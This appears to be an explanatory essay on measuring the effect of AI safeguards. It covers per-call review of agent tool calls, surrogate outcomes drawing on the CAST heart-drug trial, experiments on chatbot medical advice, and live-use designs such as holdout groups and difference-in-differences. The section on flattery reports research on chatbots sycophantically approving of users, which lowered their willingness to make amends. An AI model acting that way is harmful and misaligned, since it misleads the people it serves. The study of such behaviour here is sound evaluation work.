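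Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, which took about 20,000 H100 hours, and their error bars cover only variation from prompt wording. If scores also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 36-point fall from adding documents about well-behaved AI is 8.5 standard errors, and the 14-point fall from filtering is 3.3. Both falls would probably appear again if the models were retrained. The 6-point rise from adding documents about misbehaving AI is only 1.4 standard errors and could well be chance. It did not appear in the other scenarios, and after safety training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one.

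By the same measure, the 7.6-point fall on multiple-choice biology in *Deep Ignorance* is 1.8 standard errors, and the 11.9-point fall on the harder version is 2.8. Scores on knowledge tests may vary less between runs than this measure assumes, and the agreement among the filtered models strengthens the evidence that filtering caused the falls. But Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered model from the same pretraining run that *Deep Ignorance* used as a control, so if that run was unusual, it distorted both studies.

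### Randomising review within a task

An agent may propose dozens of tool calls in one task, and switching review on for the whole task doesn't reveal which reviews helped. Sawarni and colleagues therefore made a new random choice at every eligible call. Let Hₜ be everything on record before call t, and let Yₜ(a; π) be the final outcome if the system reviews the call (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0) and then follows rule π for later calls. The effect of a review after history h is

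b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

The researchers average this over a group of calls, such as all proposed order cancellations. They estimate three quantities:

- the effect of reviewing a call when the system keeps reviewing later calls at random
- the effect of reviewing a call when nobody reviews any later call
- the gain from a rule that reviews every call in the group, compared with never reviewing anything

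A safeguard's effect can depend a lot on which other safeguards are in place. In a hypothetical task with two calls, the agent makes a mistake at the first call 20 percent of the time, and a review of either call would catch it. Reviewing the first call adds 20 points to the success rate if nobody reviews the second, but only 10 points if the second is reviewed half the time. Reviewing both calls adds 20 points, the same as reviewing either one alone.

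The effect with later reviews at random needs the fewest assumptions, because the researchers set the probability of review, e, themselves. For each call they compute

m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀)

where A is 1 if the call got a review, Y is the outcome, and m₁ and m₀ are predictions of the outcome with and without review. The last two terms correct errors in the predictions on average, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

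The other two quantities are harder to estimate from the same data. With ten calls left and a review chance of one half, only 1 run in 1,024 would by chance get no further review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate these quantities with a model of how a review's effect depends on the history, fitted to 2,280 randomised runs. The estimates are accurate only to the extent that the model is. They checked the model against their on-off test of nine review rules. It estimated a positive gain for all nine, and the directly measured gain fell inside its 95 percent interval for eight.

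In τ-bench Retail, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls helped both when it looked something up and when it changed a record. The evidence was clear for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but the interval for the tool that changes payments included zero. For a second agent, Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference on average. Reviewing its requests for account details did help, though, and a company that saw only the average might have dropped those reviews.

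ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, gave a similar result for GPT-5 nano. Reviewing calls that dealt with time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers examined 49 groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect anywhere, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The researchers recommend using such results to choose targets for a new trial with the comparisons fixed in advance.

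The agents were fairly small models, and the reviewer in both benchmarks was GPT-6 Luna at high effort, so part of the benefit may come from having a better model do some of the work. A strong agent with an equally capable reviewer could gain much less.

### Effects under test conditions

A well-run experiment of any of these kinds measures a safeguard's effect on the test prompts, but the effect in live use can be far smaller. Suppose a safeguard cuts failures from 20 to 10 percent on elaborate jailbreaks and does nothing for ordinary requests. It lowers the overall failure rate by 9 points if jailbreaks make up 90 percent of the test, but by only 0.1 points in live use if they make up 1 percent of traffic. A developer that knows the live mix can reweight the results to match it, but reweighting can't correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

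These experiments also did not measure whether the safeguards made anyone safer. The biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* measure knowledge that might help an attacker, and the scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* ask a small model to pick one of two described actions.

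## When does a better score mean less harm to people?

A surrogate outcome is a quick or cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Doctors measure blood pressure because strokes take years to develop, and AI developers count bad replies on a benchmark because injuries to users are rare and hard to trace. An experiment can show that a safeguard lowered the number of bad replies, but concluding that it protected anyone requires a further assumption. Medical statisticians have studied that assumption for decades, partly because it failed badly in one trial.

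### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs of this class without verified evidence that they reduced sudden deaths. An estimated 500,000 patients a year took the two drugs in the United States (Molenberghs, 2022, *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*).

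The trial tested this practice on heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before the main comparison, doctors tried the drugs on each patient. Only the 75 percent whose extra beats a drug suppressed went on to the next stage, where the researchers randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. The drugs were therefore already known to improve the surrogate in these patients. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results after an average of ten months:

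| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

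Extra heartbeats helped forecast which patients would die, but they were a poor guide to treatment, because the drugs that suppressed them apparently caused fatal arrhythmias. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) points out that earlier records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this danger. Some heart-attack survivors die suddenly whatever their treatment, so without a placebo group it is easy to mistake deaths caused by a drug for deaths caused by the disease.

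The *Preliminary report* says that nobody knew whether the result applied to other patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later overextended it to heart conditions the trial never studied. Evidence for or against a surrogate is specific to the treatment and the group of people studied.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate would have to do to replace the real outcome. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should be equivalent to a test of whether it affects the outcome. Let T be 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The main condition is

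P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The main condition is that once we know the surrogate, S, also knowing who got the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome, Y, any better. The treatment must also affect both S and Y, and S must be associated with Y. The heart drugs failed the main condition. Someone who knew only each patient's number of extra beats would have expected fewer deaths in the drug group.

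For a better score on a safety benchmark to mean less harm, the score has to reflect everything the safeguard does to people. Suppose safety training makes a chatbot refuse more questions about poisons. Its score improves, but it may also refuse to help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. A benchmark that contains only malicious questions doesn't measure that harm.

The criterion can fail even when a safeguard has no side effects. In the invented market of models, capability raised the safety score and reduced failures, and a safeguard added one point to the score. Treat failures there as the harm, and let the safeguard prevent k of them per 100,000 turns. The average number of failures, given the score and the safeguard, is then

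E[Y | S, T] = 10 − 1.6S + (1.6 − k)T

The last term is zero only if k is 1.6, which means the safeguard prevents exactly as many failures as we would expect from the ordinary relation between scores and failures. A safeguard that prevents no failures violates the criterion, and so does one that prevents three.

Checking the criterion is hard too, because it takes data on the outcome with and without the treatment, and the point of a surrogate was to avoid collecting those. The answer is often vague even then. One common measure is the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains,

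(β − β_S)/β

where β is the effect on the outcome and β_S is what remains of it after adjustment for the surrogate. Molenberghs gives the example of a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate was eyesight after six months and the outcome was eyesight after a year, which is about as close as a surrogate can get. The estimated proportion was 65 percent, with an interval from −22 to 151 percent.

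A treatment can still harm some people when its surrogate meets the criterion. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the criterion holds and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5 percent of people do worse with the treatment than they would have without it. The paper's real-life example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some patients.

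### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps people on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even if the treatment works only through the surrogate. In a hypothetical example, a medical chatbot has 1,000 users, some of whom check its advice elsewhere while others act on it directly.

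| | Users who check | Users who act directly | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Bad answers without the safeguard | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Bad answers with the safeguard | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Chance that a bad answer hurts the user | 1% | 50% | |
| People hurt without the safeguard | 1.4 | 15 | 16.4 |
| People hurt with the safeguard | 0.35 | 22.5 | 22.9 |

The safeguard cuts bad answers by more than half, but the number of people hurt rises by 39 percent. Perhaps the developer tuned the safeguard on long, careful questions, which come mostly from people who check the answers, and it made the replies to short, vague questions slightly worse.

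In this example, bad answers never help anyone. For a randomly chosen user, getting a good answer instead of a bad one lowers the chance of being hurt by 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7 percentage points. The safeguard lowers the rate of bad answers by 9 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures predicts that about 14 fewer people per 1,000 will be hurt with the safeguard than without it, but about 6 more are.

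Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* that the multiplication gives the right answer if a treatment acts only through a yes-or-no surrogate and nothing unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Here the type of user influences both. Randomly assigning the safeguard wouldn't solve the problem, because each group would still contain both types. The developer would have to measure harm, or find out which users check and report results separately for each type.

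They also repeat an example modelled on the heart drugs. In it, the drug raises the chance that a patient's arrhythmia is suppressed by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises the chance of survival by 30 points on average. The drug still lowers the chance of survival by 5 points, because it mostly suppresses arrhythmias in patients who would almost certainly survive anyway.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, warns that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. A developer can't even assume that harm fell when the score did.

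### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one effect on the outcome. Dividing the second by the first produces a conversion rate, but Molenberghs compares this to fitting a regression line through the origin and a single point. Statisticians therefore turned to collections of trials. For each trial i they estimate

αᵢ = effect of the treatment on the surrogate

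βᵢ = effect of the treatment on the outcome

and then examine how well α predicts β. The share of the variation in β that α accounts for is the trial-level R².

Statisticians call it individual-level association when patients with better surrogate measurements live longer. For a benchmark, it means that models with better scores do less harm. Trial-level association is different, and means that safeguards that improve the score more also prevent more harm.

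Molenberghs reports trial-level results for two cancers, using the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies as a surrogate for overall survival. R² was 0.94 for advanced ovarian cancer and 0.57 for advanced colorectal cancer. Even with unlimited data, a fraction 1 − R² of the variance in β would remain unexplained. Knowing the effect on the surrogate therefore shrinks the standard deviation of the prediction by about three quarters for ovarian cancer but only a third for colorectal cancer.

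For AI, the equivalent would be a collection of safeguards, each with a measured change in score and a measured change in harm. An invented collection of five might look like this:

| Safeguard | Fall in benchmark failures (points) | Injuries prevented per million users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 9 |
| E | 10 | 6 |

The best-fitting line through these points is β = 0.8 + 0.7α, with an R² of 0.58. If a new safeguard lowers benchmark failures by 7 points, the line predicts that it will prevent 5.7 injuries per million users. But even if every number in the table is exact, the 95 percent prediction interval runs from −2 to 13, so the new safeguard might cause injuries.

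The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts a benefit. These five safeguards have no such threshold, because the interval includes zero however much the score improves. With 30 safeguards that followed the same pattern, the threshold would be a fall of about 4 points in the score.

No such collection appears to exist for AI safeguards. The experiments on data filtering and safety training measured changes in test results but not in harm. Studies with human participants have measured effects on people, but usually for only one or two comparisons between systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the theory of surrogates to safety evaluation and concludes that the field's methods are at an earlier stage than medicine's. It argues that a proxy supports claims about harm only if the proxy predicts that harm in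 the population concerned.

Newer statistical methods offer some help when the evidence is thin. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses several completed trials to estimate the probability that a treatment is harmful in a new trial that measured only the surrogate. It lets the relation between surrogate and outcome vary from trial to trial. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) needs only one completed study, and estimates how far the relation would have to shift before harm became likely. However, the analyst has to decide how much shift is plausible, which a single study can't show. An AI developer would also need at least one study that measured both the score and the harm.

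### Medical advice from chatbots

Randomised studies with people can test one link in the chain from a model's output to harm. In the largest example in medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants said what they would do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

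The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

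People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users.

The transcripts show where information was lost between the users and the models. The three models' responses included a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent when the models were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more symptoms later. The models produced an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model's advice to one was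 to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while the people using it scored below 20 percent. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't work much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people on this task, and only weakly related on choosing the right action.

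An exam can be a good surrogate even if its scores differ from users' results. The lack of correlation between the two is more serious, but it comes from 30 combinations of three models and ten scenarios. It therefore mostly shows that exam scores don't predict which scenarios people will find hard. Three models are too few to tell whether a model with a better exam score helps its users more.

The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages are probably outdated. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. Choosing the right action in an imagined case is itself a surrogate for health, though a closer one than an exam score.

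### Flattery and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a safeguard than the medical trial did, because they compared two kinds of chatbot behaviour rather than comparing chatbots with other sources of help. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On average, the models approved 49 percent more often than people did. In cases where a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models approved 51 percent of the time.

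Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows the average difference between people who got sycophantic replies and people who didn't.

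| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

This is good evidence that approval changes what people think about a conflict, at least for a few minutes. The effect on making amends was a third to a half as large in the live chat as in the imagined conflicts. The experiments differ in several ways, but the imagined conflicts, which are easier to measure and more artificial, may well have overstated the effect.

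It is less certain that the change is harmful. The researchers measured judgements and intentions, and did not follow people to see whether they apologised or a relationship suffered. In the imagined conflicts, most outsiders had thought the person was in the wrong, so feeling more in the right is plausibly a mistake. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

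The experiments also show that a different surrogate, user satisfaction, can mislead. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by these ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

### What users would otherwise have done

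In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) objects to how people have interpreted these results. Tappin points out that the comparison chatbot in one experiment had instructions to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would get such a response in ordinary life. Without a chatbot, they might talk to a spouse or a friend, who could be just as flattering. The 49 percent figure has a similar problem, because its human baseline comes from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists instead of people who know the user.

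Whether a chatbot appears to help people can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and didn't fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. In another trial, a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with being on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may make people worse, so the chatbot might look less effective if compared with another treatment or no treatment.

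Tappin objects to concluding from the sycophancy experiments that sycophantic chatbots leave people worse off than having no chatbot would, but doesn't dispute that the experiments measured the difference between more and less sycophantic AI. The comparison with no chatbot matters to a government deciding whether to restrict chatbots, but a developer deciding whether to make its chatbot less sycophantic needs to compare two versions of the same product. Cheng and colleagues came close to making that second comparison, because their sycophantic chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do.

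The study's other chatbot, which condemns the user, is less realistic, because a real safeguard would probably make a model more balanced. The study had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. If a safeguard moves a chatbot only a quarter of the way from approval to condemnation, its effect could be much smaller than the table suggests.

What users would otherwise do matters for other safeguards too. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon prevents harm only to the extent that the user can't easily get the same help from another model or a website, but it raises the benchmark score by the same amount either way.

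### Effects of a system and of one feature

An experiment on a chatbot can support several causal claims, and some need stronger assumptions than others. Fresh and Shin (2026) separate them in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*. They use "policy" for the rule that produces each of the chatbot's messages from the conversation so far, which includes the model, its settings and its system prompt. Three of their effects are the most relevant here:

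| Effect of | Formula | Question in the sycophancy case |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | How does putting someone in the sycophantic group change the outcome? |
| Policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | How does running one chatbot configuration instead of another change it? |
| Feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | How does more flattery change it, if nothing else about the conversation changes? |

Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a group, which may combine the effects of the opening message, the instructions to participants and the chatbot itself. If the groups differ only in the policy, and everyone in a group gets the same policy, the experiment also identifies the policy's effect. The second condition fails if the company updates the model halfway through, or if the chatbot remembers what worked on earlier participants.

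The effect of a feature of the conversation, such as incivility, is much harder to identify, because the participant helps to create the conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment with a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist calms it down and has a fairly polite conversation, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange gets worse. Both were in the same group but experienced very different amounts of incivility. If a researcher compares participants by how uncivil their conversations were, any difference in outcomes may partly reflect what kind of people they were to begin with.

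Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in the imagined conflicts by using fixed replies. But a message that differs in one feature usually differs in others, a second problem that Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the replies separately and found that it made no significant difference to people's judgements, so a friendly tone is probably not the explanation. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and perhaps that omission, not the approval itself, made people less willing to apologise.

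The policy effect is enough for choosing between two finished chatbots, but a company that wants to use a sycophancy benchmark as a surrogate for harm has to know which feature causes the harm. Treating a lower score as a benefit assumes that the feature the benchmark measures is the cause. Suppose one safeguard removes approving phrases and another adds the other person's point of view. Both could improve the score equally, but if people changed their minds because that point of view was missing, only the second would help.

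### Why surrogates are still worth using

The practical case for surrogates is strong because measuring outcomes directly can require very large studies. Molenberghs cites estimates that a trial of a heart-attack treatment needs 4,000 patients and five years if it measures deaths, but only 30 patients and two to four weeks if it measures how well the heart pumps.

The difference in sample size can be larger for AI. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a serious injury for one user in 100,000 each year, and a safeguard would halve that rate. An experiment would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect within a year. Detecting a fall from 4 to 2 percent in bad replies on a benchmark would take about 1,100 replies from each version.

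Waiting for real-world results can also be wrong. If a safeguard clearly reduces encouragement of suicide in tests, a developer may reasonably refuse to withhold it from half its users while researchers measure its effect on deaths. A new model may also replace the one under study before the results arrive.

Acting on a surrogate has worked well in some cases. US regulators approved the leukaemia drug imatinib based on blood tests, and later studies confirmed that patients lived longer, as Hsiao and Parast recount. The diabetes drug Jardiance won approval for lowering blood sugar, and results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab won approval for clearing plaque from the brain, but according to Hsiao, Tian and Parast it had no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

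Surrogates can also lead people to reject something useful. Molenberghs mentions a trial of interferon for a rare immune disorder. The treatment had no visible effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria, but serious infections fell to about a third of their previous rate. A developer that drops every safeguard that doesn't change its benchmark score could make the same mistake. It might drop a notice that doesn't change the model's replies but persuades users to see a doctor.

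How far to trust a score depends largely on how much has to happen between the bad output and the harm. When an agent deletes a customer's files, the failure and the harm are nearly the same event, so a realistic test that counts deletions is a good surrogate for harm. Medical advice hurts someone only after that person has described the symptoms, understood the reply and acted on it, and the trial by Bean and colleagues shows how much can change during those steps. They recommend testing with real users before release. Their data collection took less than eight weeks, and they paid participants about £3,000 in total.

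## How can a safeguard's effect be measured in live use?

A developer can measure a safeguard's effect on real users by giving it to some of them and not others, then comparing the two groups. Ideally, the developer chooses who gets it at random. Otherwise, the developer has to base the comparison on the order in which users got the safeguard or on the rule that determined who got it.

| Design | What it compares | Main assumption |
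|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Users with and without the safeguard, split by chance | One user's group doesn't affect another user's outcome |
| Holdout group | Most users and a small random group on the old system | The same, and the two systems differ in nothing else |
| Staggered release | Regions with the safeguard and regions still waiting | The waiting regions show what would have happened elsewhere |
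| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in two groups | Without the safeguard, both would have changed equally |
| Interrupted time series | One group before and after | The earlier pattern would have continued |
| Cutoff rule | People just either side of a limit, such as an age | Nothing else changes at the limit, and people can't choose their side |

### Random assignment and holdout groups

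Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. Both groups use the product in the same weeks, so a news story or a change in traffic affects them equally. The developer should assign whole accounts rather than single conversations, because someone who sees a crisis hotline number on Monday may still remember it on Tuesday in a conversation without the safeguard. It should also compare everyone it assigned, including people who turn off a break reminder, because they probably differ from people who leave it on.

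A holdout group is a small random share of users, perhaps 1 percent, who go without a new safeguard after everyone else has received it. The comparison can run for months, long enough to detect whether users gradually learn to ignore a warning. The holdout group has to get every other update. If it also misses a new model, the comparison measures the combined effect of the model and the safeguard.

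Large companies can run such tests on AI products. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one that Alibaba ran on a product rather than a safeguard. The company assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups by employee ID. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats, while the other 345 worked without it.

### How many observations a rare failure needs

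To compare failure rates p₀ and p₁, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

observations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 10 to 5 failures per 100,000 turns, n is about 470,000. The old system would then produce about 47 failures and the new one about 24. For a fall from 10 to 9, each group would need about 15 million turns.

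The formula assumes that the turns are independent, but one person's turns tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes m turns and ρ is the correlation between two turns from the same user, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the 470,000 rises to about 920,000. The Alibaba test produced 680,676 chats, or about 1,050 per worker. If two chats by the same worker had a correlation of only 0.01, the full set would provide about as much information as 59,000 independent chats.

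Using a holdout group leaves fewer people on the old system. When the group with the safeguard is very large, the estimate of its failure rate is almost exact, so the holdout group needs about 310,000 independent turns instead of 470,000. If the holdout group receives 1 percent of traffic, collecting that many takes 31 million turns in total.

The developer can save a lot of grading by randomising only the turns on which the safeguard would act. Suppose a classifier picks out 1 percent of turns, and these contain 8 of every 10 failures. The failure rate among them is 800 per 100,000. A safeguard that prevents 5 of the 8 lowers it to 300, and the developer has to grade only about 3,400 of these turns per group to detect that drop. The developer still needs about 340,000 turns of traffic per group to find them, and has to run the classifier silently in the group without the safeguard. This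 method misses any effect on the other 99 percent of turns.

### Difference-in-differences

A developer may release a safeguard in one region first because of a local law or because translation takes time. The invented failure rates here are per 100,000 turns:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, which gets the safeguard | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Region B, which is still waiting | 10 | 8 | −2 |

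A before-and-after comparison in region A would credit the safeguard with preventing 5 failures, and a comparison of the two regions afterwards would credit it with only 1. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3

This removes any fixed difference between the regions and any change that affected both equally. The estimate is right if region A's figure would also have fallen by 2 without the safeguard, from 12 to 10.

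Suppose that one quarter earlier the rates were 17 in region A and 12 in region B. Region A was then already falling by 5 a quarter and region B by 2. If those trends would have continued without the safeguard, region A would have reached 7 anyway, and the safeguard had no effect. Applying the method to the two earlier quarters reveals the problem, because it gives (12 − 17) − (10 − 12) = −3 for a period when neither region had the safeguard.

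Analysts therefore check whether the groups' failure rates moved in parallel before the release. This check is useful but not conclusive, because something else could happen in region A in the same week as the release. A single local event can produce the whole result when there are only two regions, though such events would tend to average out across twenty regions with a random order of release. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. Region B's rate fell by 20 percent, and if region A's would also have fallen by 20 percent instead of by 2 failures, the estimate is −2.6.

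The groups can also be defined by content instead of region. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used Google's rule that its AI search summaries may not cite Reddit communities with explicit content. They estimated that the summaries raised daily comments in the other communities by 12 percent relative to the excluded ones. If some commenters moved from one group to the other, each move affects this estimate twice, as a gain in one group and a loss in the other.

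### AI-written petitions on Change.org

The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect. The tool is a product feature, so the study illustrates the method but is not evidence about safeguards.

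The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main comparison was between the eleven weeks from 2 October to 15 December 2023 and 65 weeks before anyone had the tool. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users, because outsiders couldn't tell who had it. Change.org presumably knew who had it, and may have been able to measure the effect more directly.

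They estimated the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. A classifier they built suggests that AI wrote more than half of the petitions from users with access.

| Measure | Effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | +54 words (49%) | +47 to +60 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
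| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Vocabulary also became more varied, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be of higher quality and more persuasive. But the petitions were not more successful. The share that reached ten signatures was consistently below its level in the week before the tool first appeared. The interval for comments includes a gain of about one point, so a small benefit is possible.

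Before the tool arrived, length, reading level and varied vocabulary strongly predicted a petition's success. The tool increased all three, and afterwards they predicted success less well or in the opposite direction. Perhaps they had predicted success because committed people wrote longer petitions and also worked harder to promote them. Similarly, Corpus and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation that people who let AI write their petition may feel less ownership of it and share it less.

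The main weakness is that only one country, Australia, served as the control. Its earlier trends in style and success ran parallel to those elsewhere, but it held a national referendum during the eleven weeks, which could have changed what people petitioned about. A second analysis that added New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results, although those two countries' earlier trends matched less well.

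The researchers also looked at people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for the second, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, and the odds of getting one fell by 25 percent. The odds also fell by 17.5 percent among people who never had the tool, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the tool did harm.

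### Interrupted time series and age limits

Corpus and colleagues couldn't use difference-in-differences for every question about Change.org, because the number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in different countries. For that number, they instead forecast how many people would have written petitions without the tool. The actual number was 354 below the forecast, with an interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above, so they found no clear effect.

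An interrupted time series works similarly, but in its simplest form the forecast uses only the product's own past data. That forecast is unreliable for a chatbot like ChatGPT, whose failure rates vary so much from week to week that a drop of ordinary size after a release is weak evidence that the safeguard worked. The developer can improve the design by switching the safeguard on and off in randomly chosen weeks, provided its effects don't carry over into later weeks.

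When a rule applies only on one side of a cutoff, researchers can compare people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who are otherwise much alike. This is called a regression discontinuity design. Since December 2025, for example, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 teenagers before the limit took effect and about three months after, looking for a jump in social media use at age 16. They found no detectable jump, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms.

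The study can't rule out a moderate effect, because the researchers planned its sample size around a drop in daily use from 90 to 45 percent. They also grouped teenagers by their age at the second survey. Someone who had turned 16 a week earlier had spent most of the three months under the age limit, which could hide a jump in use at 16. The simple changes between surveys look more favourable to the law. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, a difference-in-differences of −18 percentage points. But use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law also covers.

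Friends' behavior complicates all of these comparisons. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief from a University of Chicago research institute, reports that about one in four Australians aged 14 or 15 complied with the limit, and that about two thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought complying worthwhile. A trial that restricted a few scattered teenagers would probably understate the effect of a widely obeyed limit, because their friends would still be online.

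### Users who move and graders that drift

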